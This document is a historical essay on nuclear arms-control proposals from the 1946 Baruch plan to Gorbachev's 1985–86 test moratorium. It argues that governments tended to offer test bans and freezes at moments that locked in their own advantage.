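On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

### From banning bombs to banning tests

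A test ban is much narrower than either plan of 1946. It leaves existing weapons alone but makes it hard to confirm that new designs work. It can also be easier to check, because a large explosion in the air is difficult to hide.

Public fear of fallout made the idea of a test ban popular. In 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

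The Soviet Union began calling for a test ban in the mid-1950s. In June 1957 its negotiators proposed that the nuclear powers stop testing for two or three years under international supervision. According to Time, President Eisenhower would negotiate a test ban only as part of a larger package that included a halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons. The United States had been producing this material for longer and almost certainly had more of it, so the package would have locked in a larger American stockpile.

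Some Americans thought that a test ban alone would also preserve their country's lead. In 1955 Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American nuclear weapons, wrote to Eisenhower that the United States was far ahead in hydrogen bombs and, after 56 test explosions, could accept a delay of a year or more (*Letter From the Commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission*). In August 1956 Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, that the country could accept a ban because its weapons were better than the Soviet ones. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* traces this view to the physicist Isidor Rabi.

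Eisenhower also saw the propaganda value of accepting a moratorium. In May 1954 he told the National Security Council that doing so could put the Russians "on the spot". He complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But he was reluctant to overrule the commission, and he took no action for four years.

### The Soviet halt of March 1958

In early 1958 the Soviet Union called for a joint test moratorium with the United States and Britain, and at the end of March it announced that it would stop testing unilaterally. In April Nikita Khrushchev, who had just become head of the Soviet government, wrote to Eisenhower that the Soviet Union was giving up all tests as of 31 March, and asked the Americans and British to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev tried this approach again in 1985.

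In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), Eisenhower replied that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity". They had also reserved the right to test again if the United States held its own long-announced series, which was about to begin.

The timing suited the Soviets whatever the Americans did. If Eisenhower cancelled his series, only the Soviets would have new test results. If he went ahead, newspapers everywhere would report American explosions and Soviet restraint, and Khrushchev would have an excuse to resume testing. The halt also did little to slow Soviet weapons work, since scientists need time to study one series before they prepare the next.

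State Department analysts suggested another motive, that the Soviets probably saw a test ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A ban would also help Moscow refuse any request for them from its Chinese allies. This would have been a sincere reason to want a ban, and it fits the convenient timing equally well.

### The quarrel in Washington

Eisenhower's advisers agreed that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons but disagreed about how a test halt would affect its lead. Strauss and senior Pentagon officials believed the country had to keep testing to stay ahead. James Killian, the president's science adviser, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought a halt would help preserve the lead.

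Bethe chaired a working group from the president's science committee, the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, which reported in March 1958. The State Department published the group's findings as *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, with some passages still secret. The group expected the United States to lead in nearly all weight classes of warhead by the end of the year. But there is a practical limit to the explosive force of a warhead of a given weight, and the Americans were already close to it for heavy warheads. The Soviets were further away, so they would probably improve faster. If both countries kept testing indefinitely, they would end up with comparable weapons.

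Invented scores can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a perfect warhead scores 100, and the American heavy warhead scores 90 and the Soviet one 60. More testing could add at most 10 points to the American score and 40 to the Soviet one, while a halt would keep the gap at 30. For light warheads, the American score might be 40 and the Soviet score 20. A halt would then make the Americans give up as much as 60 points of possible improvement, compared with 10 for heavy warheads.

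Strauss and his allies were mainly concerned with light warheads. According to a record in the ICAAD archive, he told the National Security Council that a suspension of testing would set back work on small "clean" weapons, which produce less fallout, and on peaceful uses of hydrogen explosions. He also expected the weapons laboratories to lose momentum. He was arguing that the United States would lose an advantage, but he weakened that argument by acknowledging that the country could still stockpile warheads for its long-range and medium-range missiles.

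Bethe's group made better arguments for Strauss's position than Strauss did. It pointed out that the Americans needed light warheads more than the Soviets did, because Soviet missiles could carry heavier loads and an American submarine missile needed about twice the range of a Soviet one to reach as many targets. Small nuclear weapons could also offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies. And by the end of 1958 the Soviets would probably have warheads good enough for most of their main needs, so a lead in quality might not matter much. The group did not agree on whether a halt would be a net military gain or loss for the United States, so Bethe's later confidence was his own judgement. In November 1958 he told Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, that the country already had weapons of "every type in every yield".

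Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, objected that the Soviets could muffle the shock of an underground test so that distant instruments would miss it. If he was right, only the United States would stop testing, and its lead would shrink faster than without a ban. Carson Mark of the rival laboratory at Los Alamos disagreed. The dispute became public in 1958, when Teller and Strauss opposed Bethe and the physicist Jay Orear before a Senate subcommittee.

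Killian's committee also feared, according to State Department records, that the Soviet Union would soon propose a ban on missile tests. It thought an early agreement on nuclear tests would make it harder for Moscow to link the two bans. The United States was behind in long-range missiles, so it wanted a freeze that covered warheads but not missiles.

Eisenhower sided with the scientists, but mostly for other reasons. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked in April 1958 whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Strauss regarded a halt as a triumph for the Russians. On 20 August, after Strauss had left the commission, the president told him that its position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

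### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Scientists from both blocs had spent that summer in Geneva working out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The halt was to begin on 31 October, when negotiations on a permanent ban would open in Geneva.

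By that date the American series was over. Bethe's group had judged that stopping it early would be undesirable and practically not feasible, and a general in charge of weapons work had worried that the commission was rushing too many tests to beat a September deadline. The United States thus timed its move much as the Soviet Union had in March, after completing a series of tests. All three countries held final tests in September and October.

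The British also objected that a test ban would lock in their position far behind the American programme. Eisenhower and Strauss secured British participation by agreeing to give Prime Minister Harold Macmillan information on weapon design.

At Geneva the main disagreement was over inspection. Instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted teams to visit suspicious sites. Eisenhower also liked the idea of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. The Soviets at first insisted on what amounted to a veto over each visit. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Memoirs are not always reliable, but he had no obvious reason to invent a weakness, and the Americans also estimated that the Soviets were behind.

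In January 1959 the Americans announced that their latest underground tests had shown such tests to be harder to detect than the Geneva scientists had thought. The Soviets accused them of creating a diversion. The Soviets were right to dispute the figures, because American analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The error took several years to come to light because the work was so secret.

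In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that a fixed yearly number of inspections would remove the need for a veto. By spring 1960 the negotiators had agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which would be under a moratorium. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, and Eisenhower and Khrushchev were due to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, ending hope of an agreement at the summit.

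Eisenhower had extended the American halt beyond its first year, over objections from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. Khrushchev was also under pressure from his military. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. President Kennedy ordered underground tests that month and atmospheric ones the next spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as they and Britain had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years to 1958.

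The Soviet Union stopped testing first and also resumed first. The working group's 1958 analysis suggests this outcome, since the country that was behind had more to learn from further tests. An American intelligence estimate from 1957 came even closer to what happened, predicting that if the Soviets badly needed to test and were likely to be caught cheating, they would openly denounce the moratorium and blame the West. Still, American generals and laboratory directors had wanted to resume testing for years, and Kennedy might have given in to them if Khrushchev had waited.

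### The treaty of 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet governments both wanted an agreement more, but they were still arguing about inspections. The Americans had first asked for 20 a year but came to regard 8 to 10 as enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev would accept two or three. These numbers were fairly close, but the two sides had not agreed on what inspectors could do when they arrived.

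The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The Americans had suggested in 1959 that the powers ban tests in the atmosphere and postpone the question of underground ones, but Khrushchev had refused because he wanted a complete ban. In the summer of 1963, after a conciliatory speech by Kennedy, he accepted a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where foreign instruments could detect tests without inspections. The three countries signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

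The narrower scope also removed most of the military objections. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had said in April that only tests "in all environments" could achieve or maintain superiority. They accepted the treaty on conditions that included further testing. Soviet scientists could also keep testing, so the treaty froze neither side's weapons. Burr and Montford judge that it helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. Its clearest benefit was to public health. A study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

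### France and China

Kennedy wanted a test ban partly to stop other countries from getting the bomb. He worried most about China, and his advisers hoped that a treaty with the Soviet Union would at least isolate it. They considered joint military action with the Soviets if China went ahead with its bomb. The Soviets were more concerned about West Germany, and Khrushchev did not respond to American hints about China.

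The Chinese understood the purpose of the treaty. They were quarrelling with Moscow, and Deng Xiaoping was there attacking Soviet policy in separate talks while the test ban negotiators were meeting. China and France refused to sign. Both regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy, because its three original signatories had exploded hundreds of bombs in the open air and were now asking other countries not to do the same.

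This lock-in objection was a good one. The treaty let newcomers test underground, but that was more expensive and favored countries with experience. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the treaty would stop a determined government, although they thought it worth a try. Its overall effect on proliferation is hard to judge, because 108 countries signed it in the following years and some of them might otherwise have tested.

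China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. In 1996, when both countries had nuclear arsenals, they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

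## The American missile freeze offer of 1964 and the limits of 1972

The 1963 test ban did not limit how many missiles the superpowers could build, and the United States was far ahead. On 21 January 1964, in a message to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a "verified freeze" on the number and characteristics of their strategic nuclear vehicles, meaning long-range missiles and bombers and the defences against them.

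### A freeze with a four-to-one lead

According to Western estimates, the United States had about 830 intercontinental missiles on land and 400 missiles on submarines at the end of 1964. The Soviet Union had about 200 on land and 100 on submarines, and less than a third as many long-range bombers.

Johnson's advisers settled on a freeze after failing to agree on cuts. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had proposed reducing nuclear delivery vehicles by 30 per cent without cutting conventional forces, according to its declassified history of its work under Johnson (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 2025). The plan was not approved, but the discussion led to the freeze proposal, which the government adopted just before the Geneva committee met.

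The Pentagon had opposed deeper cuts the summer before. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals* records Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, objecting that cuts of 50 to 75 per cent would waste the West's superior nuclear power and leave the Soviets with their superior conventional forces. He added that the Soviets' own proposal to start with missiles and bombers automatically made him question whether the idea was in the American interest.

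A freeze avoided both objections because it kept the American lead in missiles and did not cover tanks or infantry. A few days before the Geneva meeting, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent McNamara a list of 16 possible proposals. On the Pentagon's copy of the list (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*), someone wrote "emphasis" beside a freeze on strategic delivery systems and "No" beside a halt to all arms production.

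The freeze would also have required the United States to give up very little, because its build-up was nearly over. In December 1963 the budget director recommended slowing the production of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, of which 950 were planned. Among the arguments against his own advice, he listed the possibility that Congress and the public might not accept a military budget that, for the first time, included no further build-up in strategic forces (Gordon, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*).

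Johnson's officials meant to complete programmes already under way, even under a freeze. In February 1964 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the British prime minister, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, that the terms might allow the United States to finish missile submarines it had started. According to the American minutes, Bundy said the terms would also let the United States supply the missiles it had promised Britain and build the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships. Rusk was sure that no freeze would take effect for a considerable time, and almost certainly not in 1964.

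### The Soviet reply

Douglas-Home asked why the Russians would agree to a freeze. Rusk's answer implied that they would be content to stay behind. He said they already had a deterrent and would save the cost of a missile defence, which he put at perhaps $14 billion.

The first signs from Moscow were friendly. An American news script in the Marist archives reported that *Izvestia*, the government newspaper, had printed Johnson's text without distorting it. But Soviet diplomats soon attacked the freeze for allowing the multilateral force and leaving out shorter-range missiles. The second complaint was reasonable, since Rusk told Douglas-Home that the United States was then re-equipping its allies with smaller nuclear weapons. A British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress by July 1964 because the Russians would not accept the proposal (Hansard).

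Inspection was the next obstacle. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* notes that in March the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had described his government's traditional policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament". He was talking about visits to closed nuclear plants, but the principle also covered a freeze, since a freeze destroys no weapons. When the Americans explained in August how they planned to verify the freeze, the Soviets said the plan required too much inspection, although it did not call for a count of existing missiles. A Soviet delegate hinted in private that something might be possible if the Americans dropped inspection, but he made no counter-offer.

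American officials disagreed about how much inspection they needed. At the July 1963 meeting, CIA director John McCone doubted that intelligence alone could show how many missiles the Soviets kept after a deep cut. William Foster, the director of the arms control agency, replied that the United States used the same intelligence to decide how many missiles to build. McNamara answered that it allowed a safety margin of 100 per cent when building forces. A government that wants such a margin will find almost any agreed limit risky, and in 1964 the United States could have its margin only by staying far ahead.

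Foster's agency concluded in its history that the Soviet Union would not accept measures that "preserved U.S. nuclear superiority". But in a discussion of missile defences in August 1967, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, told Dobrynin that "we were not trying to freeze an advantage", according to his letter to Rusk (National Security Archive, 1967). Thompson may well have believed this, since he thought an agreement would serve both countries. Whatever the motive, the 1964 offer would still have frozen an American advantage.

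### The build-up that followed

The United States was ahead in 1964, but its lead was about to shrink. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the gap in stocks of bomb material would narrow after 1965, and that a halt to production might then no longer favor the United States. McNamara was less worried about missiles. *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966*, a book chapter on his strategy, describes his assumption that the Soviets would not try to catch up because they already had enough missiles to destroy the United States in reply to an attack.

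He was wrong. In September 1964 an official told Rusk he was alarmed that more Soviet single silos, which are harder to destroy than clustered launchers, were appearing and that the Soviets were testing new and larger missiles (National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964)). In early 1968 McNamara reported that the Soviets had more than doubled their intercontinental missiles in a year, to over 700. By the end of that year unofficial estimates in Washington put the Soviet force level with the American force of just over 1,000 (*Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, a script by the broadcaster Bill Downs).

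The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based missiles in 1967. The Soviet Union kept building and had about 1,500 by 1972. A freeze at the 1964 numbers would have kept the Americans from building some 220 of these missiles and the Soviets from building about 1,300. The Soviet lock-in objection was about as well founded as such an objection can be, because the Soviet Union was able to catch up and did so within five years.

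Johnson renewed the offer in January 1966, this time adding that the United States would explore significant reductions if the two sides made progress on a freeze, according to the American Presidency Project's *Message to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee on Its Reconvening in Geneva*. The Soviets still showed no interest. They agreed to talks on strategic arms only in 1968, when they had nearly caught up. The two governments announced the talks on 1 July, the day they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, traces the consultations behind that announcement back to 1964. Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and the talks did not open until November 1969, under President Richard Nixon.

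### Several warheads on one missile

By then the Americans had a new lead. In August 1968 they had begun testing missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. After the main rockets of such a missile burn out, a small manoeuvring platform releases the warheads one at a time, adjusting its course before each release, so that a single missile can strike several places far apart. The Soviet Union had tested a missile that scattered three warheads, but not one that could aim them separately.

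The Americans wanted MIRVs mainly to get through Soviet missile defences. *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in a biography of the American official Paul Nitze, explains that the Minuteman III carried three warheads to overwhelm any defence the Soviets might build. A defender would need at least three interceptors for each missile launched.

MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two states each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two accurate warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys 500 silos, and the victim still has 500 missiles to fire back. With three warheads on each, 667 missiles can destroy all 1,000 silos, and the attacker has 333 missiles left. The first MIRVs were not accurate enough for this, but later ones might be.

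MIRVs were also hard to count. Satellites could photograph a silo, but the photographs could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried. Radars and ships could track flight tests, however, so MIRVs were easiest to stop before a state had finished testing them.

The State Department's *Summary of Actions* records that American officials, after hearing the Joint Chiefs' views, agreed to leave guidance systems and re-entry vehicles off the list of missile parts to be controlled under Johnson's 1964 freeze. The United States might therefore have been able to add warheads to permitted types of missile during the freeze, depending on how the negotiators defined a missile's "characteristics".

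### The two MIRV proposals of 1970

On 9 April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend their MIRV programmes. Later that month in Vienna, the American delegation proposed a ban, and the Soviets soon replied with a different one.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | banned | allowed |
| Production | allowed | banned |
| Deployment | banned | banned |
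| Checking | inspectors on site | each side's own satellites and radars |

The American terms would have stopped the Soviets from learning whether their own MIRVs worked. The Americans had been testing for twenty months and could have kept their designs and even built a stock of warheads and platforms. If the agreement collapsed, they could have fitted these to missiles quickly, while the Soviets would have been starting their tests. The Joint Chiefs had earlier questioned whether MIRVs even needed full-scale tests before deployment (State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*). If they were right, a test ban would have done little to stop a country with American experience from deploying MIRVs.

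The Soviet terms would have stopped the Americans just before they deployed their first Minuteman IIIs that June, while letting Soviet engineers test until they caught up. The Americans objected that they could not verify a production ban without inspectors in Soviet factories, which the Soviets would not allow. Once the Soviets had a tested design, they might have built MIRVs in secret and put them on missiles that looked the same from outside.

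Each government had proposed to ban the activity it could most easily do without. Neither formally offered to ban testing, production and deployment together. A combined ban would have met the American worry fairly well, because secretly stockpiled Soviet MIRVs would have been of little use without tests. But it would have left only the Americans knowing how to make MIRVs, so the Soviets might have refused it too.

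Critics later suspected that Nixon's government had added the demand for inspectors to make sure that Moscow refused. The Pentagon did want to keep MIRVs, and the Soviet refusal was predictable. The Soviet offer looks no more serious, since it included no way to check factories. Both sides let the subject drop, and the Americans went on fitting MIRVs to their missiles.

### The interim agreement of 1972

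Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two sites for missile defences. The interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning silos and submarine missile tubes, for five years. Negotiators chose to count launchers because satellites could see them. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them, which removed the dispute over inspection that had blocked Johnson's freeze.

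The table shows what the agreement covered and two important things it left out. The figures are American estimates because the Soviet government did not give its own.

| In 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, built or being built | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 740 |
| **Total under the freeze** | **1,710** | **2,358** |
| Long-range bombers (not covered) | about 450 | about 140 |
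| Warheads on missiles and bombers (not covered) | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |

Either country could add submarine launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only by retiring the same number of older launchers, so the totals could not grow. The Soviet Union had 38 per cent more launchers, while the United States had more than twice as many warheads and was adding more by putting MIRVs on existing launchers.

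The 1972 agreement secured the Soviet lead in launchers and left the Americans free to extend their lead in warheads, which helps explain why both sides signed. Each government could cite a real number to support the belief that it had come out ahead. In 1964, by contrast, the United States led in everything the freeze would have covered, so the Soviets had no lead to protect.

The United States had also gone from leading in launchers to trailing, and it was falling further behind because the Soviets had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year while it added none. It was also pressing for a limit on offensive missiles. In the winter of 1970–71 the Soviets had wanted to settle missile defences first, but Nixon insisted on dealing with both together. The American position in 1972 therefore fits well with the idea that freezes come from states that are losing ground in the weapon concerned.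 The American offer of 1964 contradicts that idea, unless the Joint Chiefs' forecast mattered more than McNamara's.

Each side led on different measures, but that alone was probably not enough to produce the 1972 limits. Satellites had also become good enough to replace inspectors, Congress was tired of military spending during the Vietnam War, and Moscow wanted trade and recognition as an equal. Without satellites, the two governments probably would not have agreed to any freeze on launchers.

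### Second place

Members of Congress disagreed over whether Nixon had frozen the United States in second place. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, argued that he had. The Soviets had more launchers, and their largest missiles could carry several times the payload of a Minuteman. He said the Americans led in warheads only because the Soviets had no MIRVs, and that once the Soviets had them, their larger missiles would carry more warheads.

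Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, answered that the agreement had not caused the Soviet lead in launchers. The United States had no program that could have produced more launchers within the five years, so the gap would have grown without a freeze. This argument was stronger than Jackson's for those five years but weaker for the years after. Laird, the defense secretary, made his support for the agreements conditional on funding for a new missile submarine and a new bomber, which fits Maurer's view of why American officials accepted limits.

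Congress approved the agreement, but the Senate first voted 56 to 35 for an amendment by Jackson asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Congress accepted the freeze as a temporary measure but wanted equality in a permanent one.

The Soviets began testing MIRVs in 1973 and were putting them on missiles by the middle of the decade. One of the new missiles, which NATO called the SS-19, carried up to six warheads and replaced a much smaller missile in silos that the agreement allowed the Soviets to enlarge slightly. American negotiators had sought a definition of a "heavy" missile that would have prevented this, but they had to settle for stating their own view. By the early 1980s Soviet land-based missiles carried more than twice as many warheads as American ones, although the American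 total was still higher.

In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a new treaty with the equal limits Jackson had wanted. Each country could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers and fit MIRVs to 1,320 of its missiles. The MIRV limit was higher than the number either side had deployed. Kissinger told reporters the next month that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

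## Soviet moratorium offers in the 1980s

The missile limits the superpowers negotiated in the 1970s left out intermediate-range missiles, which could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. In the second half of that decade the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a new mobile missile of this type with three warheads that could hit any capital in Western Europe. Between 1982 and 1986 Soviet leaders offered to halt deployment of the SS-20, anti-satellite tests, nuclear tests and the testing of missile defences. They were far ahead in intermediate-range missiles, but in the other areas they were behind or had reason to expect they soon would be.

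### Brezhnev and the SS-20

Leonid Brezhnev first offered a freeze in 1979, while NATO was deciding whether to station new American missiles in Europe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he would hold the Soviet SS-20 missile force at 120 if NATO rejected the American missiles. NATO ministers approved them on 12 December 1979 and gave the Soviets four years to negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles.

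In early 1981 Brezhnev again proposed a moratorium on new missiles in Europe, in his *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan*. That November Reagan answered with the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing.

On 16 March 1982 Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would deploy no more SS-20s in its European territory. American officials rejected the offer the same day and put the Soviet force at 300 SS-20s, including those in Asia (Reagan Library, 1982).

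| | SS-20s (warheads) | New American missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev's offer of 1979 | 120 (360) | 0 |
| Brezhnev's halt of 1982 | 300 (900) | 0 |
| NATO's plan, if the SS-20s stopped at 300 | 300 (900) | 572 |
| Reagan's zero option | 0 | 0 |

The Americans objected that Brezhnev's halt did not apply east of the Urals, from where SS-20s could still reach Western Europe. They called the offer a "propaganda gesture" that would "legitimize Soviet superiority". Their criticism was largely fair, because Brezhnev was ahead but NATO was about to start catching up. He was asking it to give up its preparations to deploy 572 missiles in return for a pause that he could offset by deploying more missiles in Asia.

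Soviet officials denied that they were ahead. According to a 1983 American paper in the Reagan Library, they claimed rough equality in Europe by counting British and French missiles. Those missiles could hit Soviet cities, but the United States did not control them and could not offer to limit them.

The two governments also disagreed about whether Soviet deployment had stopped. A Soviet spokesman said that no SS-20s had gone into European territory since November 1981, while Caspar Weinberger, the American defense secretary, said that the Soviets were deploying one every five days (Papers Past's *SS20 spread ‘halted’*). Both statements could be true if the new missiles were going to Asia. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published *The Hard Truths of the Brezhnev Legacy* after Brezhnev died in November 1982. It says that deployment continued but does not make clear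 where.

Reagan's offer was also lopsided, since it would have traded missiles the United States had not yet deployed in Europe for Soviet missiles already in place. Time called the offer a public relations triumph but impossible to negotiate.

### The American freeze campaign

Two weeks after Brezhnev's announcement, Reagan used much the same argument against Americans who wanted a nuclear freeze. Their proposal was far broader than Brezhnev's and applied everywhere, so the Soviets could not have gone on building in Asia.

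*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, criticizes the freeze in its chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* because it would have left Europe with 300 SS-20s and no American equivalent. The freeze campaign replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, so a gap in one class of missile did not amount to Soviet superiority. American submarines could already destroy any target in the Soviet Union, with or without Pershings in Germany.

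The campaign was probably closer to the truth about the balance in long-range weapons. A secret Soviet paper from 1986 described the two countries' long-range forces as on a par. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* includes this paper and three other documents from the files of a Central Committee official. The paper dates from four years after the argument began, but the MX missile was only then entering service.

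Reagan's argument was stronger on the trend, since a freeze would have stopped the European deployments, the MX and the B-1 bomber. But losing those programs would have been a reason to oppose a freeze even if the United States was not behind. The Nitze biography describes core Reagan supporters who hoped to "match and surpass the Soviets in every category", which a freeze would also have prevented.

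Congress never imposed a freeze, but the campaign seems to have had an effect. The Congressional Research Service (1982) judged that the movements in Europe and America played a significant part in moving the administration from studying arms control to negotiating.

### Anti-satellite weapons

In 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty at the United Nations against stationing weapons in orbit. The treaty would not have covered the Soviet Union's own anti-satellite weapon, a ground-launched interceptor deployed in the early 1970s. A broader draft in August 1983 would have required states to destroy their existing anti-satellite systems. At the same time, Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, announced that the Soviet Union would stop its own tests.

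The United States had no comparable weapon in service, but it was about to test a small missile launched from a fighter aircraft. The missile first flew in January 1984 and hit a satellite in September 1985. A fighter could take off from many airfields, whereas the Soviet interceptor needed a large rocket and a fixed launch site. The Soviet Union was therefore ahead when Andropov made the offer, but likely to fall behind within a few years. The timing resembled that of the Soviet test halt of March 1958, which also followed Soviet tests and came just before American ones.

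The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it saw no reliable way to verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons. In December 1985, Congress nonetheless barred tests of the American anti-satellite missile against objects in space for as long as the Soviets kept to their moratorium. The Air Force later cancelled the missile.

Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, explains Andropov's offer as a continuation of earlier Soviet efforts and a response to scientists who were campaigning against space weapons. Soviet records do not support the view that it was a reply to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that Reagan had announced in March 1983. Podvig found that the Soviet commission in charge of arms programmes held about twenty meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything linked to Reagan's plan.

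The Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite tests did not cover development, and in November 1984, two weeks after the second American test flight, the Soviet government ordered work on its own aircraft-launched weapon. But it did not resume testing against satellites when the Americans overtook it. The moratorium was still in force in the late 1980s, when it complicated work on modernising the older Soviet interceptor. The government probably would not have kept the moratorium so long if it had only wanted to delay the United States.

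### Gorbachev stops nuclear tests

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and at first repeated Brezhnev's offer. In April he halted the deployment of missiles aimed at Western Europe until November, when the Netherlands was due to decide whether to accept 48 American cruise missiles. By then about 110 of the 572 American missiles were in place, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

Gorbachev gave up more in his next moratorium, which halted all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. He asked the United States to stop testing too, and extended the halt several times, finally to 1 January 1987.

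In a December 1985 statement, American officials gave three arguments against a moratorium (Reagan Library, 1985). The Soviets had broken an earlier one in 1961 with some 40 explosions in a few weeks, a test ban was hard to verify, and the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and credible. NATO specialists added that the Soviets had already tested the warheads for their two newest long-range missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*.

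Gorbachev then weakened the objection about verification. On 5 December he wrote to Reagan that if both countries stopped testing, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to look into suspected cheating. The administration still refused, and in August 1986 a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was not in American security interests, which suggests that verification had probably never been the main obstacle.

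According to papers that Holloway published, Soviet experts had postponed three tests for an X-ray laser, a weapon that would turn part of a nuclear explosion into a beam able to destroy missiles in space. They believed that the Americans had carried out ten such tests and had kept working on these weapons during the Soviet halt. They expected the United States to gain superiority if only the Soviet Union stopped testing, and the existing parity to last if both countries stopped. They also expected a full ban to complicate the development of warheads for an improved version of one of the new missiles, so NATO's suspicion about those missiles was at best partly right.

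The experts therefore wanted the Americans to join for as long as possible. If Reagan refused, they suggested offering a ban that would begin in one or two years, so that Soviet scientists could first speed up their testing and catch up. They also worked out what would happen if the two countries lowered the limit on underground tests, then 150 kilotons.

| Limit per test | What the Soviet experts expected |
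|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | No practical change for either country |
| 50 kilotons | New warheads up to about 100 kilotons, and beam weapons |
| 20–30 kilotons | Most beam weapons still possible, but no new long-range warheads to overcome American defences |
| 10 kilotons | Small battlefield warheads, with limits on beam weapons |
| 1 kiloton | No new hydrogen weapons, and an American advantage from better computers and laboratories |

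The Soviets preferred a limit on nuclear tests of between 10 and 50 kilotons, because below 10 the Americans could do more with calculations alone. Like Baruch and Gromyko in 1946, they wanted terms that looked even-handed and suited their own side.

By December 1986 Soviet officials wanted to resume nuclear testing. The five signatories of a secret memorandum to the Central Committee counted 23 American tests during the moratorium and warned that more restraint might harm Soviet security (Wilson Center, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986). They proposed waiting for the first American test of 1987 and then testing no more often than before the moratorium, to keep the political credit. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed three weeks later (Owens, *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, 1987).

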